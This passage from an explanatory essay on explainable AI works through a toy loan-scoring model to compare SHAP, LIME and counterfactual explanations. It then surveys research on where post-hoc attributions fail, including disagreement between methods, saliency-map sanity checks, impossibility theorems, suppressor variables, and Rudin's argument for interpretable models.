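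A person can have any one of these without the others. The lender's formula gives functional transparency, but someone who has only the formula doesn't know whether the code calculates it correctly. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey found unnoticed coding errors by running the same calculation in two standard software packages and comparing the results. The formula also doesn't show whether the missed payment in the applicant's file is a billing error. Finding that out requires run transparency, because the formula and the code may both be correct. Hardware can cause similar problems even when the program has no mistakes. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of telescopes carried by balloons.

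Engineers know how a neural network is trained, and they can trace how every unit responds to a new picture, at least in a smaller network. According to Creel, they would still not know why the network classified the picture correctly or how much each unit contributed to the result. They would lack functional transparency, which is a description of the rules at a level that people can use.

Some explanation methods use the model's weights. DeepLIFT, for example, works backwards through a network's layers to calculate how much each input contributed compared with a reference input. Other methods ignore the weights and only feed the model new inputs to see what comes out. Both kinds have to condense a very large number of facts about the model into a few numbers or a sentence, and leave nearly everything out. The three best-known approaches differ in what they keep, and the refused applicant's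 score of 65 is a simple enough example to show how.

### Dividing up the score: Shapley values

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. The applicant loses five points through the interaction between the missed payment and the loan, and it is difficult to decide how to divide those points between the two features.

In the 1950s, the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide money that several people earn together, when each would have earned a different amount alone or in a smaller group. He imagined the people joining one at a time, recorded how much the total rose as each one joined, and averaged each person's contribution over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats a model's features as the people and its prediction as the money.

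The calculation needs a starting point, so we use a reference applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, no missed payments and no existing loan, whose score is 50 + 40 = 90. Our applicant scored 25 points lower. We now change the reference applicant's features to match our applicant's, one at a time.

Lowering the income from 40 to 30 always costs 10 points, whenever we do it. The other two features depend on the order. If the missed payment comes before the loan, it costs 10 points and the loan then costs 5. If the loan comes first, it costs nothing and the missed payment then costs 15. Three features have six possible orders, and the missed payment comes before the loan in three of them. The averages are:

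- income: −10
- missed payment: (−10 − 15) / 2 = −12.5
- existing loan: (−5 − 0) / 2 = −2.5

Together they account for all 25 points. The five points from the interaction have been split equally between the missed payment and the loan.

The general formula for the share of feature i among n features is:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum has one term for each set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the missed payment, the sets are no features, income alone, loan alone, and both. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes in score are −10, −10, −15 and −15, so the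 weighted sum is again −12.5.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of assigning additive shares that meets three conditions. The starting value and the shares must add up to the actual prediction, so here 90 − 10 − 12.5 − 2.5 = 65. A feature that is missing from the input must get no share. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are included, its share must not fall. These conditions are reasonable, but the proof applies only after someone has decided what leaving a feature out means. In our example, that decision is the choice of reference applicant.

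The shares depend on the reference. If the reference is the neighbour who differs from the applicant only in never having missed a payment, the missed payment accounts for the whole 15-point gap. If it is the better-paid sister, income accounts for all 10 points, and if it is the applicant's own record from last year, the loan accounts for all 5.

These are the same answers that the applicant's "but" questions received under Miller's account, and the match is not a coincidence. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that attributions are contrastive explanations, and that existing methods based on Shapley values disagree because each uses different references. It recommends that the person who wants the explanation start with a contrastive question and then choose references to fit it, rather than leave that choice to the method's designers as a technical detail.

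SHAP itself normally starts from the average prediction, which is what somebody would expect without knowing any of the applicant's features. This amounts to averaging over many references, which can hide the differences between them. If the only two references were the person with the score of 90 and the neighbour, the average shares would be −5 for income, −13.75 for the missed payment and −1.25 for the loan. These correctly account for the 20-point difference between the applicant's 65 and the average reference score of 85, but they differ from the shares for either reference alone.

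Three features give eight combinations, but the number doubles with each added feature, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample of combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted regression, which fits a simple formula to many results at once. They adapted it from LIME, which also fits a simple formula.

### Copying the model near one case: LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues named their method Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME. "Model-agnostic" means the method works on any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. LIME creates many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. It then presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

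In their notation, f is the model, x is the input to be explained and g is a candidate from a family of simple models, G. LIME chooses

ξ(x) = argmin<sub>g∈G</sub> L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f on the altered inputs, π<sub>x</sub> gives less weight to inputs farther from x, and Ω penalizes complexity. In practice, Ω limits the number of features, for example to ten.

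LIME also gives its explanations in terms people can understand, even when the model's own features mean nothing to them. For a text, the altered versions leave out some of the words, and for a picture they grey out some patches. The explanation then consists of words or patches, whatever numbers the model uses internally. But if a model labels pictures "retro" because of their overall brownish tint, no selection of patches will reveal that.

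Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of what such an explanation can uncover. They trained a model to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. For one message, LIME showed that the prediction depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned from the messages' formatting, so its 94% accuracy was weak evidence of how well it would perform elsewhere.

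We can work through a small version by hand for the refused applicant. If we keep the income at 30 and change only the other two features, there are four possible cases.

| Missed payments | Existing loan | Model's score | Formula fitted to the first three cases | Formula fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 65 | 66.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 78.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 68.75 |
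| 0 | 0 | 80 | 85 | 81.25 |

The first three rows are the applicant and the two cases that differ from the applicant in one feature. A linear formula fits them perfectly:

85 − 15M − 5L

If we add the fourth case and give all four equal weight, the best linear formula is:

81.25 − 12.5M − 2.5L

The penalty for the missed payment has fallen from 15 points to 12.5 and the penalty for the loan has halved, although the model and the applicant are the same. Neither formula is a mistake. The first gives the exact effect of changing either feature alone, but it predicts that changing both would add 20 points, when it would add 15. The second correctly predicts the 15 points for changing both, but its scores are off by 1.25 points in every case, including the applicant's own.

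LIME's weights put it between the two. If a case with one change counts a quarter as much as the applicant's own case, and the case with two changes counts a sixteenth as much, the penalties are 14 and 4. Somebody has to decide how quickly the weights fall, and an applicant who received only the two penalties would not know that anyone had made that decision.

The four-case formula's penalties equal the Shapley values for the same features, as they always do when there are only two features and all the cases have equal weight. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's shares do not equal the Shapley values in general, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose the weights by rule of thumb. LIME's shares may therefore not add up to the prediction. For example, the four-case formula gives the applicant 66.25 instead of 65.

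With more features, LIME can't try every altered input, so it draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty but takes longer. On a laptop, with 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for one from Google's Inception image classifier.

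Taking more samples does not determine how large an area the simple formula should cover. Wachter and colleagues compare this with a driver who asks which way is north. For a short trip, pointing is enough, but a road that starts out northwards may double back, and the best advice for a long trip may be to head for a motorway in another direction. They fitted straight lines to the same curve, around the same point, over ranges of different widths. The line rose or fell depending on the range, so a higher value of the feature seemed to raise the score in one explanation and lower it in another.

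Keeping the formula local does avoid one objection. Browne and Swift ask why anyone would use a deep network if a simpler model can capture its decisions. This is a good objection to a simple copy of the whole network, but not to LIME, because its formula has to match the network only around one input and would be useless as a replacement.

### Finding the nearest approval: counterfactual explanations

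A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Wachter and colleagues proposed it to help people affected by automated decisions understand those decisions and act in response. They define it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain features had certain values, and would have returned another score if those features had had different values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

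The refused applicant has three counterfactuals that each change only one feature: the application would have been approved with no existing loan, with an income of 35,000 euros, or with no missed payment.

For a model that is too large to work through by hand, a computer can search for the change. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are right. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They hold the parameters fixed and adjust the input, x′, until the output reaches a target, y′:

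argmin<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large if the output misses the target, and the second is the distance between the new input and the original. The program raises λ step by step, which gives the first part more weight, until the output is close enough to the target.

The result depends on how one measures distance, because an extra 5,000 euros and one fewer loan are in different units. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Suppose this is 10,000 euros for income and 0.5 for the loan, because half of all borrowers have one. The higher income is then a change of 0.5 and paying off the loan a change of 2, so the program would recommend the higher income. If the deviation for income were only 2,000 euros, the higher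 income would be a change of 2.5, and the program would recommend paying off the loan. The measure fails for missed payments if more than half of borrowers have none, because the deviation is then zero and the program can't divide by it.

The search can also produce people who could not exist. With a target of exactly 70, it might return a version of the applicant who missed two-thirds of a payment. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with their network for law students. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the program returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4.

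They corrected this by allowing only 0 and 1, but the result still depended on how they measured distance. The network predicted a below-average first year for one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When the distance ignored the features' different scales, the smallest change that gave an average prediction was to make the student white and raise the grade average to 5.3, which is above the top of the usual American scale. Once the distance accounted for each feature's spread, the smallest change was to make the student white and raise the grade average to 3.4 and the exam score to 33.4.

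The counterfactuals changed the student's race, so they are evidence that the prediction depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome. The applicant who hears only about the income could likewise wrongly conclude that the loan made no difference.

For this reason, they recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one. They also think the method is practical for companies, which can provide a few counterfactuals without revealing how the model works or exposing other people's data.

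### Different questions, different answers

| Method | Question | Answer for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference with a score of 90 | How should we divide the 25 points between this score and the reference? | Income −10, missed payment −12.5, loan −2.5 |
| Shapley values, neighbour as reference | How should we divide the 15 points between this score and the neighbour's? | Missed payment −15 |
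| Linear formula fitted to four cases | Which simple formula comes closest to the model's scores in these cases? | −12.5 for a missed payment, −2.5 for a loan |
| Counterfactuals | Which changes would have led to approval? | No loan, or an income of 35,000 euros, or no missed payment |

These answers seem to conflict about the loan. It has the smallest share in the first row, a tenth of the gap, and none in the second. But removing only the loan would have reversed the decision.

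This is partly because the Shapley value of the loan is an average. The loan lowers the score by five points for someone with a missed payment and does not change it for someone without one, so its share is 2.5. The applicant has a missed payment and would gain the full five points by paying off the loan. If they relied on the loan's share instead, they would expect a score of 67.5 and might decide not to pay it off. The formula fitted to four cases would mislead them in the same way, since it predicts 68.75 for an applicant with a missed payment and no loan.

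The other part is the pass mark, because attributions divide up the score, while the decision depends on whether the score reaches 70. Suppose another applicant earns only 20,000 euros, is otherwise identical, and scores 55. Against the first reference, the attributions are again −2.5 for the loan and −12.5 for the missed payment. But paying off the loan would now raise the score only to 60, so the applicant would still be refused.

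A large share can also make no difference to a decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), which compares counterfactuals with SHAP in three case studies, makes this one of its two main objections to using importance weights to explain decisions. For example, someone with an income of 60,000 euros, two missed payments and no loan scores 50 + 60 − 20 = 90. Against the same reference, income contributes +20 and the missed payments −20. But the lender would still approve this person with the reference applicant's income (a score of 70) or with no missed payments (110). The other objection is that weights don't show whether or how a feature influences the decision. The figure of −2.5, for instance, doesn't show that paying off the loan would be enough.

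Counterfactuals would still be of little use to an engineer who wanted to know how heavily the model penalises missed payments in general. Wachter and colleagues call local formulas and counterfactuals "generally incomparable", because someone who wants one gains nothing from the other.

Some separate explanation methods address a whole category rather than a single prediction. Creel describes how researchers at Google investigated what an image network had learned about dumbbells. They started with random noise and altered it repeatedly, keeping the changes that raised the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that all the network's training photographs of dumbbells showed someone lifting them. An engineer could use this finding to choose better training pictures, but it would not explain why the network had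 mislabelled a particular photograph.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest thinking of all such explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function, much as an average summarises a population. A country's average and median incomes can differ widely without either being wrong, and people have learned which to use for which purpose. Bordt and colleagues complain that research papers seldom discuss how the statistics from explanation methods relate to the questions people have.

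The fifth premise, that a separate method reports the cause truly, therefore requires the method both to be right about the model and to answer the question the person asked. Every number in the table is calculated correctly from the lender's formula, but an applicant who took the loan's share of −2.5 as advice would still draw a false conclusion.

For the lender's model, anyone can check both by hand. For a large network, it is hard even to say what it would mean for an explanation to be right about the model. LIME might explain a flu diagnosis with a short list of symptoms that matches the network's behaviour for similar patients. But as Creel points out, the network never produces such a list in reaching the diagnosis.

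## Whether separate methods tell the truth about the model

A list of symptoms offered to explain a network's flu diagnosis can be more or less faithful to what the network computes, even though the network never makes such a list. To judge how faithful an explanation is, one has to turn it into a claim about the model that could be false. For example, "Your missed payment took 15 points off your score" implies that the same application without the missed payment would score 80 instead of 65. Anyone who can run the lender's model can check that without reading the formula, and could check a similar claim about a large network in the same way.

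### True of the model or true of the borrowers

An applicant might take the sentence to mean that people who have missed a payment are worse at repaying loans. As the billing-error example showed, that could be false even if the explanation is faithful. Conversely, an explanation could mention something that affects repayment but that the model ignores.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that Shapley values can meet either standard, depending on how one fills in the features left out of a calculation. *Interventional* Shapley values fill them in with values from randomly chosen other people, regardless of the applicant's remaining features. *Observational* ones use values typical of people who share those remaining features.

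Suppose that nobody has a loan or a missed payment, so the lender's score is simply 50 + I. Half of all borrowers rent their homes and earn 30,000 euros each, and the other half own theirs and earn 50,000. An applicant who rents and earns 30,000 euros scores 80, ten points below the average of 90. The interventional shares are −10 for income and 0 for renting, because the model receives no information about housing. The observational shares depend on how the expected score changes as each fact is learned. If renting is learned first, the expected score falls from 90 to 80, and learning the income then changes nothing. If income is learned first, it accounts for all ten points and renting for none. Averaging the two orders gives each feature −5, so half of the shortfall is attributed to renting even though the model does not use it.

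Chen and colleagues tried both versions on real data. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by their shares, and set the features to their average values one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that ranking is more useful to someone who wants a different decision from this model. In a second experiment, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, plus noise. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, which suits a biologist who wants to learn about the genes rather than the model.

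### Early doubts

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often found two explanation methods disagreeing about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists were asked how they settle such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

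Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between explanation methods to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input or what it means to leave a feature out, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Two methods that make different choices can disagree without either being wrong, as with the refused applicant, whose attributions used different references. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This spares users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

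*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported more worrying results for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an attribution method gives the most weight. The researchers replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and computed the maps again. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that describes the network should change. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

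Other methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Results were mixed for *Integrated Gradients*, which moves in a straight line from a reference picture, often a black one, to the actual picture and adds up the network's response to each pixel along the way. After the randomisation, the bird was still recognisable in its maps, but whether a pixel counted for or against the label had become random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that, of the methods it tested, all those that left the gradients unmodified on their way back through the network reacted to random weights. The failure is therefore specific to certain methods. But passing the test is only a minimum, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the network does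 with them.

Providers can also use explanations to mislead people deliberately. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) list several demonstrations that a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations, and note that auditing them afterwards is hard. LIME and SHAP, for example, run the model on invented inputs, some of which rarely occur in reality. A lender could exploit this by building a model that recognises such inputs and scores them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. An easier way for a company to mislead people, which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, is to calculate several explanations honestly and, if the methods disagree, send out the most convenient one.

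### What an attribution leaves open

Choosing methods more carefully would prevent some of these failures. But in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result that applies to every attribution method with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share.

A method is *complete* if it meets the condition, familiar from SHAP, that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average output for the references:

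Σ<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>j</sub> = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Bilodeau and colleagues call a method *linear* if it treats each feature separately whenever the model does. For example, if a model adds a function of income to a function of missed payments, the method must give income the same share as it would if the model were the income function alone.

In a model of this additive kind, the two properties together leave no choice about the share for income. It has to be the value of the income function for the applicant minus its average value over the references, and the course of the function between those points makes no difference. Suppose that the score depends only on income, that the applicant earns 30,000 euros and that the reference is an income of 40,000. Here are three models that a network could learn, with straight lines between the points:

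| Income in euros | Score in model A | Score in model B | Score in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| 30,000 (applicant) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 35,000 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| 40,000 (reference) | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Share for income | −10 | −10 | +10 |

An applicant who is told that their income lowered their score by ten points will probably assume that earning a little more would help. An extra 1,000 euros adds a point in model A but takes one off in model B. Model C is identical to model A for incomes between 25,000 and 35,000 euros, yet its share for income has the opposite sign because the two models differ at the reference.

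Suppose someone sees only the share and has to say whether the score rises or falls with income near 30,000 euros. Any rule they use must treat models A and B alike. If they answer "rises" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, so the rule does no better on average across the two models than a coin toss.

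Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any two kinds of local behaviour that a user wants to tell apart. There are always models that differ in exactly that respect and give the feature the same share. In the terms of statistical testing, no rule that relies on the share can beat

specificity = 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rule's chance of being right about the hardest model with one kind of behaviour, and sensitivity is its chance of being right about the hardest model with the other.

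The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take many values around the applicant's, and some of the reference values must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way near the applicant and differently elsewhere. Networks made of the most common type of unit satisfy this, since they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. The lender's formula does not, because it adds a fixed number of points for every thousand euros. Someone who knows this about the model can rule out model B, so the share of −10 is informative to them.

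This result describes the worst case, and training might seldom produce anything like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also measured average performance. In one simple family of curves, ax<sup>n</sup> − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve, the attribution had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used each method to judge, for 20 test cases per dataset, whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, were much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method did noticeably better than chance.

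A share of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the score. If a model scores 80 at incomes of both 30,000 and 40,000 euros, income gets a share of zero, even if the model scores 90 in between. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' estimated survival.

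They suggest deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. One extra run at 31,000 euros gives 81 in model A and 79 in model B, which answers the question that the share could not. Harder questions need more runs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network reacts to ten pixels in which a watermark might appear, and can assume a limit on how steeply the output changes. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and without false alarms, whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. SHAP also runs the model many times, but it uses mixtures of the input and the references and then condenses the results into one number per feature, whatever the user wanted to know.

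Günther and colleagues extend the pessimistic result to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other inputs that the prediction alone does not rule out. If the model could be any smooth function, its gradient at one input is uninformative, because the slope may change immediately next to that input. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative once the user knows the model is simple enough, for example that the tree has limited depth.

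How much a counterfactual reveals about a model depends on how the program found it. "You would have been approved with an income of 35,000 euros" reveals nothing about an income of 36,000 if nothing else is known about the model. If the program guarantees that this is the nearest approval, however, the applicant also learns that every closer application would fail. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model allows useful local explanations like this for all its inputs only if it is already simple. If they are right, an auditor could not get such explanations for every input of a complex model. An applicant who intends to resubmit exactly the application in the counterfactual is less affected, since they need to know about only one other input.

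### Features that help without being related to the outcome

An explanation can be exactly right about a model and still give a strange impression of the world. Suppose a disease and old age both raise blood pressure, but old and young people are equally likely to have the disease. Let z be 1 for a patient who is ill and −1 for one who is healthy, and let n be 1 for an old patient and −1 for a young one. The model receives the patient's blood pressure relative to the population average, x<sub>1</sub> = z + n, and age, x<sub>2</sub> = n. The four combinations of illness and age are equally common.

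| Patient | z | x<sub>1</sub> (blood pressure) | x<sub>2</sub> (age) | x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and old | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill and young | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy and old | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy and young | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A doctor who knows only blood pressure can diagnose patients with readings of 2 or −2, but has to guess when the reading is 0, because those patients could be ill or healthy. Overall, the doctor will be right 75% of the time. Age alone is useless. The model x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> is always right, because it subtracts the effect of age from the blood pressure and leaves z. It gives age as much weight as blood pressure, although age is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*.

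For the patient who is ill and young, the Shapley values are 0 for blood pressure and +1 for age if the reference is the average patient, with 0 for both features. They attribute the whole prediction of illness to the patient's youth. The arithmetic is correct, and the result makes sense because an average blood pressure is high for a young person. But a doctor who saw only the two numbers might reject a perfect model as absurd, or conclude that young people are at greater risk.

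In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed a more general case, in which the noise in the two features can differ. If the noise in x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> has correlation c and standard deviations s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, the best model gives x<sub>2</sub> a weight of −cs<sub>1</sub>/s<sub>2</sub> times the weight of x<sub>1</sub>. With a correlation of 0.9 and s<sub>1</sub> twice s<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> gets a weight 1.8 times as large as that of x<sub>1</sub>, with the opposite sign, even though only x<sub>1</sub> is related to the target. They found that gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give credit to the suppressor, x<sub>2</sub>.

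A common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks as important and measures how much worse the model performs. The explanation passes this test despite the problem, because removing age lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%.

Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors make explanations unsuitable for most of the purposes people want them for. A doctor can't judge a prediction by whether the highlighted features make medical sense. A scientist can't assume that those features are likely causes of the disease, or even that they are associated with it. The features are also poor targets for treatment, since changing a suppressor may change the prediction but not the patient's health.

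Checks for discrimination can go wrong too. Suppose the table describes job applicants, z is ability, x<sub>1</sub> is a test that favours one group and x<sub>2</sub> is membership of that group. The model's average output is 0 for both groups. An auditor who noticed the large weight on group membership might order the company to remove that variable. The model would then use only the biased test, and its average output would become 1 for the favoured group and −1 for the other. Using group membership offset the test's bias and disadvantaged no one, though it might still be unlawful.

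The attributions are still faithful to the model. If the ill young patient were old and had the same blood pressure, the output would change from 1 to −1, so the model responds to age. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that "importance" can mean influence on the model's decision, but argues that no feature should count as important unless it is statistically related to the target. This seems too strict for some purposes. An applicant who wants a different decision from the lender needs to know which features the model responds to, even those that have nothing to do with repaying loans. But this faithfulness does not help the doctor or the scientist, because their questions are about patients.

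Some methods meet the stricter requirement in at least some cases. For linear models, the Pattern method replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across real patients. In the table, the covariance is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies the same correction to the local formulas that methods such as LIME produce. On artificial images where the researchers knew which pixels mattered, their method assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than established methods did. The method needs representative training data, which someone outside the company may not have.

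### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, researchers using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) noticed that a network had learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, and the watermark stood out in the resulting map. People often cite this as evidence that attribution methods can expose such shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the watermark would have stood out anyway.

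They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so the watermark helped to tell the animals apart. The second had the watermark on half of the pictures of each animal, and the third had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 networks, using five ways of dividing the data and five random starting points.

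The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. When shown one dog and one cat from that version, they scored the dog higher 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained with evenly distributed watermarks scored the dog higher about 89% of the time on every version.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and two forms of LRP, to test pictures with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the pixels in its area received about twice as much weight as the average pixel. This happened in all three groups of networks, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the weight on that area, depending on the method. Whether the network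 had learned to use the watermark as a clue or had seen it equally often on both animals explained only 2% to 3%.

The methods mostly seemed to respond to how conspicuous the watermark was. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about equally well. But for the version of SHAP and one form of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the weight on that area instead of raising it. This is probably because these methods in effect measure each pixel from zero, and bright pixels are far from zero on the original scale but close to it on the reversed one. In a second study, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, most of the methods also gave more weight to lightness in brighter pictures, whatever the networks had learned about it.

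These figures don't prove that every map was unfaithful. A network trained on pictures where watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs may process them in order to subtract them, just as the medical model subtracts age. A watermark may also disrupt a network trained without any, and the success rate of those networks did fall from 90% to 87% when half of the test pictures had one. But maps used to look for shortcuts need to differ between a network that takes the shortcut and one that doesn't, and these maps barely differed. It would be more reliable to run the network on the same pictures with and without the watermark and compare the outputs. A map might still be useful for suggesting what to remove, but it shouldn't be treated as the result of that test.

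### Simplifications that give understanding

Scientists often learn from descriptions they know are false. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract each other, and this helps them understand how pressure depends on temperature. The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc methods on these grounds. In his view, they are idealised models of an AI system, which misrepresent it in some respects but can still give people genuine understanding of it.

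LIME's formula for the refused applicant, 85 − 15M − 5L, is an idealisation of this kind. It leaves out the interaction but correctly shows that, for this applicant, the missed payment matters three times as much as the loan. An explanation can therefore be useful without being completely faithful, so approximation alone is not a good reason to reject post-hoc methods.

But physicists know when their simplification fails, for instance at very high pressure, whereas an applicant who receives LIME's formula usually doesn't know how far it applies. Günther and colleagues propose supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is near the input, which would help. The defence also covers only simplified descriptions of the model. A saliency map that stays the same after someone randomises the weights isn't one, because it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

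Scientists who use AI models often want to understand something beyond the model, such as a disease or the climate. They may train a model until it predicts well, apply a method that faithfully explains the model, and treat the explanation as an insight into the phenomenon. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the predictions and the explanation are both perfect. Good predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and a faithful explanation shows how the model arrives at them, but neither shows that the world works the same way as the model.

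The ill young patient illustrates their point, because the model is never wrong and the attribution is exact, yet being young has nothing to do with the disease. A better explanation method would not change this. Oh and Jin make the same point about research that traces a network's internal circuits. Such research describes the network in more detail but doesn't establish that anything in nature has the same structure.

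They do think such explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but only if the researcher also draws on something else, such as an established theory, evidence from similar systems whose workings are already known, or an experiment. Many scientists hope for more, but they would treat any other unexpected pattern in their data in roughly the same way. A researcher who suspected from the attribution that young people were at greater risk could compare the proportions of young and old patients who were ill, and would find that they were the same.

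## Using models that people can read

Many problems with post-hoc methods arise because the explanation comes from something other than the model that made the prediction. Rudin proposes using a model that people can read, which needs no separate explainer. The usual objection is that a readable model would perform less well, which is the fourth premise of the argument for separate methods.

### Rudin's objection

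In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining an opaque model with a second model built to copy its predictions. If the copy matched the original for every input, nobody would need the original, because people could read the copy instead. If the copy doesn't match everywhere, a person who has only the copy can't tell which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a copy agrees with a lender's opaque model on 90% of applications. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 would get reasons for a decision that the lender's model did not make, and no applicant would know whether they were one of the 100. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, and therefore can't trust the model it is meant to explain.

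The lender could find those 100 applicants by running both models and comparing the results. But even perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same features. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and is 9 for people aged 20 and 3 for people aged 40 or 60. Half the members of group A are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. This formula reproduces every score exactly, with A = 1 for members of group A and 0 for the others:

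score = 9 − 0.15 × age + 3A

The formula seems to show that belonging to group A adds three points, although the real score ignores group membership. A 40-year-old member of group A would expose the mistake, because the formula gives 6 and the real score is 3, but the data contain no such person.

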